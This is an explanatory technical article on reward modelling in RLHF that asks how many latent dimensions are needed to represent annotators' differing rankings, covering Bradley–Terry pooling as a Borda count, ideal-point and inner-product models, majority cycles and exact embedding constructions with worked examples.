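# How many latent dimensions a reward model needs to represent its annotators' rankings

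## Annotators, rankings and latent dimensions

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the more people like the response. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Annotators often disagree, which a single number per response cannot represent, so some researchers give each annotator a position in a space of d dimensions and compute a different reward from each position.

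How large d should be is partly a mathematical question. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, have a firm answer for voters' rankings of candidates when those rankings are complete and free of errors. It is also a statistical question, because the data used to train reward models are usually incomplete and contain errors.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

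*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses that people wrote. They then collect people's comparisons of responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The second stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

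The unit of data is the pairwise label, a record that one annotator preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on responses from many language models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa but added that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. Some teams collect many labels at once by having annotators rank several responses. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

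To learn from such labels, a developer needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is then

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 3 into 95%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. If label j records a preference for y_j⁺ over y_j⁻ as responses to x_j, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

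Σ_j log σ(r(x_j, y_j⁺) − r(x_j, y_j⁻)).

This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the network by gradient descent. Most pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method is still in commercial use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers build Bradley–Terry reward models on Llama 3.1 70B and use the scores to guide reinforcement learning.

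The likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it, and no amount of data can reveal the constant. The likelihood also does not include the annotator's identity. When one function r is fitted to everyone's labels, it gives a pooled score, and a disagreement between two people looks the same as one person's hesitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that using the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values really are a single number. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, the wording of the instructions and disagreement about values.

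### Rankings and profiles

Social choice theory starts from rankings. A ranking orders m alternatives from best to worst, without ties, and a profile lists the rankings that n people give over the same m alternatives. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, call these people voters; here they are annotators, and the alternatives are usually a model's responses to one prompt. A ranking determines which alternative is preferred in each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs. These preferences cannot contradict each other, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Pairwise labels collected separately may not be consistent in this way.

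The running example is a small profile of two annotators' rankings. A user asks a chatbot how to stop hiccups. Response A is one sentence long, B is a paragraph and C fills a page. Annotator 1 likes brevity and ranks them A, B, C. Annotator 2 wants some explanation, but preferably less than a page, and ranks them B, C, A. They agree that B beats C but disagree about the other two pairs. A pooled score puts the three responses in one order, so it can't match both rankings.

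A latent dimension is one coordinate of the space in which annotators and responses get their positions. It is called latent because the fitting procedure infers it from the preferences and nobody measures it directly. The number of these coordinates is d, though some papers write K or J. This number is different from the width of the language model's internal representation, which some papers also call d. Liu and colleagues list that width as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Annotators can share that whole representation but differ along only two or three directions in it.

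### The ideal-point model

There are two common ways to get from positions to preferences. In the ideal-point model, annotator i has a point v_i, response y has a point z(y), and the annotator prefers whichever response is nearer:

i prefers y to y′ exactly when ‖v_i − z(y)‖ < ‖v_i − z(y′)‖.

The idea comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who developed it for a single dimension in work published in 1950 and 1964. Bennett and Hays extended it to multiple dimensions in 1960 (Peters, 2016, *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*). *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applied it to reward models by replacing the difference of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with a difference of squared distances.

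One dimension, roughly length, is enough for the hiccup example. Suppose A is at 0, B at 2 and C at 3, with annotator 1 at 0 and annotator 2 at 2. Annotator 1 is then at distances 0, 2 and 3 from the three responses, which gives the order A, B, C. Annotator 2 is at distances 2, 0 and 1, which gives B, C, A. A placement like this, which reproduces every preference of every annotator, is called an exact embedding.

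### The inner-product model

The alternative is to give each annotator a set of weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of annotator i as

r_i(x, y) = ⟨w_i, φ(x, y)⟩ = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_id φ_d(x, y).

All annotators share the d features φ_1, …, φ_d, and each has their own d weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a feature might score. The individual reward r_i replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the data must record who gave each label.

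A model with a positive weight on a feature treats more of it as always better, while an ideal-point model allows for too much as well as too little. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, draws the same contrast between money, which everyone prefers more of, and temperature, where most people prefer something in the middle but differ on exactly where.

The difference shows up in the hiccup example. With one feature, a positive weight ranks the responses by that feature and a negative weight reverses the order. If annotator 1 ranks them A, B, C, the only other strict order available is C, B, A, and annotator 2 has neither. So the inner-product model needs d = 2 where the ideal-point model needed d = 1. Expanding the squared distance shows where the extra dimension comes from:

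−(v − z)² = 2vz − z² − v².

The term v² is the same for every response, so it cancels in every comparison. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features z and z², with weights 2v and −1.

| Response | Position z | Squared distance, annotator 1 (v = 0) | Squared distance, annotator 2 (v = 2) | Features (z, z²) | Reward, annotator 1, weights (0, −1) | Reward, annotator 2, weights (4, −1) |
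|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | (2, 4) | −4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 1 | (3, 9) | −9 | 3 |

The same expansion works in any number of dimensions, so an ideal-point model with d dimensions is an inner-product model with d + 1 features, in which every annotator has the same weight on the last feature. Values of d from two papers are therefore not directly comparable if one paper uses the ideal-point formula and the other uses the inner-product formula.

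### Too few dimensions and too many

A model with too few dimensions cannot represent some disagreements. Suppose a third annotator joins the hiccup example and ranks the responses A, C, B, because they find a paragraph neither quick nor thorough. Each of the three responses is then somebody's last choice. On a line, one response must lie between the other two, and the middle response is never the furthest from any annotator, so no arrangement on a line can reproduce these rankings. In a plane, the responses can form a triangle, and each can be the furthest from some annotator. According to *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022), two dimensions are enough for every set of rankings of at most three alternatives, however many annotators there are.

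Restricting the weights can lower accuracy as much as removing a dimension. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built 60 artificial annotators with conflicting tastes and measured held-out accuracy, the share of pairwise labels kept out of training that a model predicts correctly. A model with one feature and a non-negative weight scored 51%, which is chance level, while a one-feature model that allowed weights of either sign scored 89%. The restricted model caught up when it had two features, as expected from the algebra, because its second feature can be the negative of its first.

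Too many dimensions let the model fit noise in an annotator's labels. Each annotator has d free weights. Suppose d is 20 and an annotator has labelled 20 pairs. Unless the 20 feature differences are linearly dependent, some set of weights reproduces all 20 labels, even if the annotator chose each one by tossing a coin. Barreto and colleagues warn that if d and the shared network are both too large, the model may in effect become a separate reward model for each annotator.

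Eldagla and colleagues fitted reward models to real labels from 200 participants in Community Alignment, a multi-country preference data set. One weakly regularised model predicted 99.5% of its training labels but only 61% of held-out ones, which is worse than the 64% of the ready-made reward model it started from. Its held-out accuracy was close to that 64% at d = 1 and fell as d rose. A second model, trained with a penalty on the size of its reward directions, predicted 72.5% of training labels and 67% of held-out ones over the same range of d. A large d did harm only when regularisation was weak, so a value of d means little unless the regularisation is also known.

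### Three questions about d

Someone choosing the number of latent dimensions, d, might be asking which rankings d dimensions can represent, how many dimensions the data can identify, or how many improve prediction. These questions can have different answers, and much confusion comes from using the answer to one to settle another.

Preferences can be represented in d dimensions if some placement reproduces them. That placement is identified only if the data single it out, and often they do not. In the hiccup example, the features (3, 1) for A, (2, 3) for B and (1, 2) for C, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), reproduce both rankings just as well as the features in the table, but they have nothing to do with length. Each coordinate simply copies one annotator's ranking. More labels do not completely solve this problem. Eldagla and colleagues point out that, when weights can take any sign, multiplying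 the features by any invertible d × d matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. The rewards may therefore be well determined while the individual coordinates are not, which is a reason for caution before calling one of them "formality".

Data without annotator identities determine even less. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same overall preference shares. If half of all labels favour A over B, the annotators might form two camps with firm opposing preferences, or they might all be undecided.

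After fitting their better model to the Community Alignment labels, Eldagla and colleagues removed every annotator-specific term, and held-out accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On artificial data with strong individual tastes, an annotator's own reward direction beat another annotator's by 40 points, so the method can find such tastes when they take a form it can use. The team does not rule out weaker individual preferences in the real labels, or ones that the representation encodes differently.

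Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, proved that any n complete rankings of m alternatives can be represented exactly in the ideal-point model with min{n, m−1} dimensions. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, extended this result from Euclidean distance to the p-norms, a family of distance measures. For two annotators and three responses, the formula gives 2, one more than the hiccup example used, because the formula has to cover every possible set of rankings and some sets need fewer dimensions. For a thousand annotators who all rank the same nine responses, it gives 8.

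## What one pooled score keeps and loses

A pooled score ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order for everyone. In the inner-product model, it corresponds to a single feature to which all annotators give the same positive weight. It makes sense to ask whether a pooled score is enough before choosing d.

A pooled score can represent how large a share of annotators prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses, or margin, is the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first, so it should be 2.2 when 90% of annotators prefer it and 0.4 when 60% do. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on pairs that several annotators had judged, and found smaller margins when the models learned from the share of votes than when they learned only which response had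 the majority. But a small margin can mean either that everyone has a slight preference or that two groups have strong and opposite ones.

With three or more responses, the margins must also add up, so the margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. The two annotators in the hiccup example rank the responses A, B, C and B, C, A. They split evenly over A and B and over A and C, so both of those margins should be zero. That would make the margin between B and C zero too, but both annotators prefer B to C. If every pair has equally many labels, the best Bradley–Terry fit is a compromise, with rewards of about 0.76 for B, 0 for A and −0.76 for C.

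| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first response | Prediction of the pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 50% | 68% |
| A against C | 50% | 68% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The pooled order is B, A, C, which is not the ranking of either annotator.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which order a pooled score produces. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. Write p(y, y′) for the share of labels that prefer y to y′. The Borda count of a response is its average share against the other m − 1 responses:

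B(y) = (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{y′≠y} p(y, y′).

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled Bradley–Terry score orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

The reason is that the slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the best fit, which gives one equation for each response y:

Σ_{y′≠y} σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ_{y′≠y} p(y, y′).

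The fit therefore has to match each response's total, but not its share in any particular pair. In the table, the two predictions for B add up to 150%, and so do the true shares. Raising a response's reward raises the left-hand side, so responses with larger totals get higher rewards.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, and a reward function that can take any value on any response. It also requires that a best fit exist, which a small penalty on squared rewards guarantees. A neural network trained on a finite data set meets these conditions only approximately, so it may not reach the optimum that the theorem describes.

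The response with the highest Borda count need not be the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample that fits the hiccup responses. If six of ten annotators rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and one ranks them C, B, A, then most annotators rank A first, but B has the highest Borda count, with 13 points to A's 12.

| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
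|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Response A is the first choice of six annotators, and a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. But B has the higher Borda count because nearly everyone prefers it to C, so the pooled score ranks B first. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer B to A. This isn't obviously bad, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of four people. But it gives annotators a reason to misreport their rankings, because A would come first if two of the six who favour it falsely ranked B last.

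The order also depends on which responses the developer happened to compare, which is harder to defend. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the Borda result to unequal sampling and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When sampling is unequal, each rival counts in proportion to how often it is sampled. In the example with ten annotators, B comes first only if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. Below that, A comes first, although no annotator has changed their mind. Collecting more labels in the same proportions won't change the order.

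Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing the sampling could alter the Borda order in 306 of them and the top option in 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough.

### Strength of preference

A label records which response an annotator prefers but not by how much. Suppose everyone gives response A a reward of 0, while half the annotators give B a reward of 3 and the other half give it −1. B's average reward is then 1, so B is better than A on average. If the two halves give B rewards of 1 and −3 instead, its average is −1 and A is better. The labels split 50–50 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such data. Their proof assumes that annotators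 never err, but Shirali and colleagues proved the same result for annotators who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Shirali and colleagues also show how pooling can favour a response that nobody feels strongly about. In their example, one third of users give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short summaries, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries have the higher average reward, but the Borda count favours medium ones. The effect is small in this example, as medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either long or short ones.

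If annotators' departures from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, then, under a mild further condition, the Borda order matches the order of average rewards, so pooling preserves that order. The two orders can differ when disagreement is concentrated on some responses, for example when one group cares a great deal about a particular kind of answer.

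Predicting a distribution of rewards for each response, instead of a single number, keeps some of the lost information. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of it so that the prompt didn't indicate the criterion. They took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A pooled score ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of them, compared with 4% for a score trained on harmlessness alone. A model that predicted distributions, and scored each response by the low end of its distribution, ranked the harmful answer higher for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the pooled score.

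A wide score distribution is a useful warning that labels conflict, but the model still predicts the same ranking for everyone. In the Gaussian version, the predicted winner is always the response with the higher mean. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so pairwise labels cannot determine the size of the spread. They solve this by also labeling whether each response passes two quality thresholds.

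### When every pair splits evenly

Suppose half of a large group rank the hiccup responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so the pooled score gives all three responses the same reward. A group with no preferences that answered at random would produce the same splits, as would several other populations.

| Population | Split on every pair | Latent dimensions needed |
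|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50–50 | 0 |
| Half rank A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50–50 | 1 |
| Half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B | 50–50 | 1 |
| One sixth hold each of the six possible rankings | 50–50 | 2 |

The last population needs two dimensions because each response is somebody's last choice, which is impossible on a line. So anonymous labels can be compatible with zero, one or two latent dimensions, even with only three responses and unlimited labels. The labels also don't determine how many people like each response best, since B is nobody's favourite in the second row and half the group's favourite in the third.

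Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved exactly how much anonymous labels leave open on a single pair. Score a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and let μ be the average over all annotators. Let τ be the variance between annotators' own average answers, which is large when people have firm but different preferences. Finally, let α be the share of answers in which an annotator has no preference but the form demands a choice. Anonymous labels determine μ and are compatible with every combination that satisfies

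α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For an even split, μ is 0 and τ can range from 0, where every annotator picks at random, to 1, where half always pick one response and half always pick the other. An 80–20 split has μ = 0.6 and still allows any τ from 0 to 0.64. Asking the same annotator the same question twice reveals τ, which separates random errors from stable disagreement, and a "no preference" option reveals α.

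### Majority cycles

Pooled labels can also contain a pattern that no single ranking can match. If a third annotator joins the two in the hiccup example and ranks the responses C, A, B, then two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. All three Borda counts are 50%, so all three responses get the same pooled score, and any strict order would contradict at least one majority.

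Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles with a model that scores pairs of responses. In its simplest form, each response y has two coordinates, a(y) and b(y), and the score of y against y′ is

s(y, y′) = a(y) b(y′) − b(y) a(y′).

The probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(s(y, y′)). Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, the score is a(y) − a(y′), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. If the responses lie on a circle around the origin, the score depends on the angle between them. Placing A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees makes A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. With a radius of about 0.89, each of these wins has a probability of two-thirds, as in the example.

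Adding pairs of coordinates lets the model reproduce any table of pair scores, including some that consistent annotators could not produce. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a group of consistent annotators can't have majorities above two-thirds on all three pairs. The model, however, can represent a cycle with 90% majorities on all three.

On four data sets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, the pair-scoring model predicted 100% of preferences correctly and Bradley–Terry models between 50% and 63%. Bradley–Terry models could not have reached 100%, because they rank responses in a single order, which can satisfy only two of the three preferences in a cycle. Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.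 With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 74.9% accuracy, while the pair-scoring model averaged 80.3% with two coordinates, 82.3% with six and 81.0% with eight. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 90.6% and the best pair-scoring model 91.9%.

Extra outputs could help a small model for other reasons, so these gains do not show that the ordinary comparisons contained cycles. Training language models with the new scores gave mixed results. In one comparison using the smaller base model, the win rate against GPT-4-turbo rose from 42% to 46%, but the win rate corrected for answer length fell from 40% to 36%.

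The coordinates in this model describe how responses compare with each other across all annotators. They are different from the latent dimensions counted by d, and annotators have no positions in this model. If annotators split evenly on every pair, all the scores are zero, regardless of which population produced the labels.

### Several reward functions without identities

A developer who has vote shares but no annotator identities can still train several reward functions that rank responses differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a weighted set of them, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the two original hiccup annotators, one function that ranks A, B, C and another that ranks B, C,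 A, each with weight one half, give shares of 50% for A over B, 50% for A over C and 100% for B over C, which the single pooled score could not match.

An ensemble can be much smaller than the crowd. One way to build it is to draw k annotators at random and give each their own reward function. If a share p of the whole crowd prefers y, the expected squared error of the sample's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, however many annotators there are. But the paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

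The paper's practical method adds reward models one at a time. It fits the first to the vote shares and each new one to the remaining error, then adjusts the weights. The researchers applied it to four data sets with several judgements per pair. People made the judgements in three of them, and the fourth used automated scores. Combining two to four reward models gave a lower error on held-out prompts than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and improvement slowed at around six.

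That comparison is less demanding than it may seem, because a fixed ranking predicts that everyone agrees. On a pair that splits 60–40, it is off by at least 40 percentage points, while a pooled Bradley–Terry score can predict 60%. The number of functions is not an estimate of d, because different ensembles can match the same shares. For example, when every pair splits evenly, the second, third and fourth populations in the table above each provide a perfectly calibrated ensemble.

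### Shared directions from an anonymous crowd

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymous labels to build rewards for individuals. Its method learns from comparisons of trajectories, which are recordings of what a simulated robot or car did. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector. For every label, the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction, or its opposite, can serve as a reward. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives the most weight to the directions that best predict the answers.

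The team compared this with a single pooled reward and with a version that uses annotator identities to train the network. Each simulated user cared about one objective, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle.

| Test | Pooled reward | Anonymous labels | Labels with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, robot arm with four goals | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Held-out accuracy, humanoid | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
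| Held-out accuracy, kitchen robot with four tasks | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Task success, kitchen robot with two tasks | 27.4% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
| Task success, kitchen robot with four tasks | 0.0% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

Anonymous labels did as well as identified ones for the robot arm. In the kitchen, anonymous labels produced rewards that predicted choices fairly well, but robots trained on those rewards rarely did what the user wanted. The method also worked for users whose objective was missing from the training labels. After 30 answers from such a user, accuracy for the robot arm was 94% with anonymous training labels and 100% with identified ones.

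These results do not contradict the impossibility proofs, because the method personalises to a new user from answers known to come from that one person. The shared directions also depend less on the crowd's preferences than the description suggests. Reversing a label reverses a difference vector, but both vectors lie along the same line. Labels therefore affect the PCA only through the average vector that it subtracts, which is close to zero when opposing preferences cancel out. The directions then describe how the trajectories differ, regardless of what people prefer. They are useful if people's tastes happen to follow the main differences in behaviour, which is plausible in tasks built around a few separate objectives. Kalra and colleagues also set the number of directions in advance, after trying several values, rather than deriving it automatically from the labels.

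### Which preferences belong to the same person

All these methods miss how annotators' preferences on one pair of responses relate to their preferences on another. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Both populations split evenly on A versus B and on C versus D, and everyone ranks A and B above C and D. But annotators who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, and D to C in the second.

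A pooled score, a pair-scoring model or a calibrated ensemble fitted to one population would fit the other equally well. Asking each anonymous annotator to rank three responses wouldn't help tell the two populations apart, because they also give the same rankings of any three responses. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) also describes two populations of this kind, with four items and two equally common types of people.

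A personalised reward model needs this information because someone who has just chosen A over B should get C in the first population and D in the second. Finding out which population the annotators come from requires only a record that two labels came from the same person, not names or demographic data. Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to estimate how much rewards vary between people. They prove that standard estimators cannot do this consistently from anonymous data. In the four-response example, one annotator who labelled both A against B and C against D without error would be enough to tell the two populations apart.

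## The number of dimensions that always suffices

In *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) define a number of dimensions as sufficient for n annotators and m alternatives if every profile of that size has an exact embedding in that many dimensions. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2007, *Journal of Mathematical Economics*) showed that min{n, m−1} dimensions are sufficient in the ideal-point model.

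The formula takes the smaller of n and m − 1 because there are two ways to build an embedding. One uses n dimensions, however many alternatives there are, and the other uses m − 1, however many annotators there are. Either embedding also works in a space with more dimensions, since every point can have the coordinate 0 in the extra ones.

### One dimension for each annotator

The first construction gives each annotator an axis. Write rk_i(j) for the rank that annotator i gives alternative j, from 1 for the best to m for the worst. Alternative j goes at the point

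z(j) = (−rk_1(j), …, −rk_n(j)).

Annotator i goes at distance c along axis i, so their point v_i has c as its i-th coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Along axis i, the alternatives that annotator i likes best are then the nearest. The other axes also contribute to the distance, and the squared distance shows by how much:

‖v_i − z(j)‖² = (c + rk_i(j))² + Σ_{k≠i} rk_k(j)² = c² + 2c·rk_i(j) + S(j),

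where S(j) is the sum of the squares of all n ranks of alternative j. The term c² is the same for every alternative, so it does not affect the order. The term 2c·rk_i(j) puts the alternatives in exactly the order that annotator i wants. S(j) can work against that order, because it depends on everyone's rankings, but it does not grow with c. A large enough c therefore makes the middle term decisive for every annotator at once, which proves that n dimensions are enough.

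Zeitlin and Coupette illustrate this with five alternatives, two annotators and c = 10. Annotator 1 ranks the alternatives a1, a2, a3, a4, a5, and annotator 2 ranks them a2, a4, a5, a1, a3. The annotators are at (10, 0) and (0, 10).

| Alternative | Position | S | Squared distance from annotator 1 | Squared distance from annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (−1, −4) | 17 | 137 | 197 |
| a2 | (−2, −1) | 5 | 145 | 125 |
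| a3 | (−3, −5) | 34 | 194 | 234 |
| a4 | (−4, −2) | 20 | 200 | 160 |
| a5 | (−5, −3) | 34 | 234 | 194 |

The distances from annotator 1 increase from a1 to a5, matching that annotator's ranking. The squared distances from annotator 2 are 125 to a2, 160 to a4, 194 to a5, 197 to a1 and 234 to a3, which also match. The narrowest margin is between a5 and a1. Annotator 2 ranks a5 one place higher, which lowers its squared distance by 2c = 20 relative to a1's, but annotator 1 ranks a1 first and a5 last, and the resulting difference in S offsets 17 of the 20. With c = 8, the reduction would be only 16, and annotator 2 would be nearer to a1 (145) than to a5 (146). Any c above 8.5 works for this profile.

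### How far away the annotators must be

To find a value of c that works for every profile, suppose annotator i ranks alternative j in place r and alternative l in the next place. Going from j to l increases the squared distance along axis i by

(c + r + 1)² − (c + r)² = 2c + 2r + 1,

which is smallest, at 2c + 3, when r = 1. Along each of the other n − 1 axes, the squared distance can fall by at most m² − 1, which happens when that annotator ranks j last and l first. The order is therefore right in every profile if

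2c + 3 > (n − 1)(m² − 1).

The condition can't be relaxed for this construction because the worst case occurs in some profiles, where one annotator ranks j first and l second and everyone else ranks l first and j last. Most profiles need only a smaller c. For two annotators and five alternatives, the condition requires c to be above 10.5, but 10 was enough in the example.

With 100 annotators and 100 alternatives, the right-hand side is 99 × 9,999 = 989,901, so c must be greater than 494,949. This puts the annotators almost 495,000 units from the origin, while the coordinates of the alternatives only run from −1 to −100. An annotator's least favourite alternative is only about 100 units further away than their favourite, so the whole ranking depends on differences of 0.02% in distance. If a developer stored these distances in bfloat16, a number format common in neural network training that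 keeps two or three significant digits, all hundred would round to the same number.

Some pairs are even closer. If c is 494,950, the squared distances of j and l differ by only 2 in the worst case, while those of two neighbouring alternatives that the other annotators rank alike differ by about 990,000. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model uses these squared distances, scaled so that the second kind of pair has a 90% probability of being ranked correctly. The worst pair then has a probability of about 50.0001%, which is practically a coin toss even though the embedding is exact. A larger c would help that pair, but it would also make all the distances more alike relative to their size.

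An exact embedding must place the alternatives at strictly different distances from each annotator, because otherwise the requirement would be too easy to meet. Peters points out that if a tie in distance counted as agreement with either preference, two dimensions would reproduce any profile, since all the annotators could be at the centre of a circle with all the alternatives on it. An embedding whose distances differ by 0.02% is not degenerate in this way, but it is close, so someone judging a fitted embedding should check the size of the differences as well as the order.

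Still, these coordinates are easy to write down, since 494,950 takes only 19 binary digits, whereas embeddings in fewer dimensions can need far more precision. Peters proved that, for any fixed d of at least 2, some profiles can be embedded exactly in d dimensions only with coordinates whose total number of binary digits grows exponentially with n + m. A profile may therefore have an exact two-dimensional embedding but none whose coordinates can be stored as ordinary floating-point numbers.

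### One dimension fewer than the number of alternatives

The second construction is useful when there are more annotators than alternatives. It places the alternatives at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all the same distance apart. For three alternatives this is an equilateral triangle, and for four it is a regular tetrahedron.

The algebra is simplest with m coordinates. Let alternative j be at e_j, the point whose j-th coordinate is 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. The coordinates of each of these points add up to 1, so all m points lie in the flat slice of space where x_1 + … + x_m = 1. This slice has m − 1 dimensions, and distances within it are ordinary Euclidean distances. If an annotator is at a point v in the slice, their squared distance from alternative j is

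‖v − e_j‖² = ‖v‖² − 2v_j + 1.

Only the term −2v_j differs between alternatives, so the larger the coordinate v_j, the nearer the annotator is to alternative j. Setting the favourite's coordinate to m, the next one's to m − 1, and so on down to 1 reproduces a ranking, and dividing all the coordinates by their sum, m(m + 1)/2, puts the point in the slice.

For the hiccup responses A, B and C, this gives the following positions for the two original annotators and the third, who ranks the responses A, C, B.

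| Ranking | Position | Squared distance from A | Squared distance from B | Squared distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (3/6, 2/6, 1/6) | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| B, C, A | (1/6, 3/6, 2/6) | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| A, C, B | (3/6, 1/6, 2/6) | 0.39 | 1.06 | 0.72 |

The three annotators had no exact embedding on a line, but they fit in this plane, as would annotators with any of the other three possible rankings. For each pair of the alternatives A, B and C, the points equally far from both form a line through the centre of the triangle. These three lines cut the plane into six regions, one for each ranking. With four alternatives, six planes through the centre of the tetrahedron cut the space into 24 regions. In general, m alternatives give m(m−1)/2 boundaries and m! regions, one for each ranking.

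The simplex does not have to be regular. Bogomolnaia and Laslier also describe which arrangements of m points can represent every profile. With three alternatives, any triangle will do, and in general it is enough that the m points do not all lie in a flat space of fewer than m − 1 dimensions. To see why, choose any target value t_j for each alternative, with smaller values for those the annotator prefers. The annotator's position v has to satisfy

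‖z(j)‖² − 2⟨v, z(j)⟩ = t_j + s for every j,

where s is a constant that does not affect the order. These are m linear equations in m unknowns, namely the m − 1 coordinates of v and the constant s. They have a solution for every choice of targets if the points do not lie in such a flat space.

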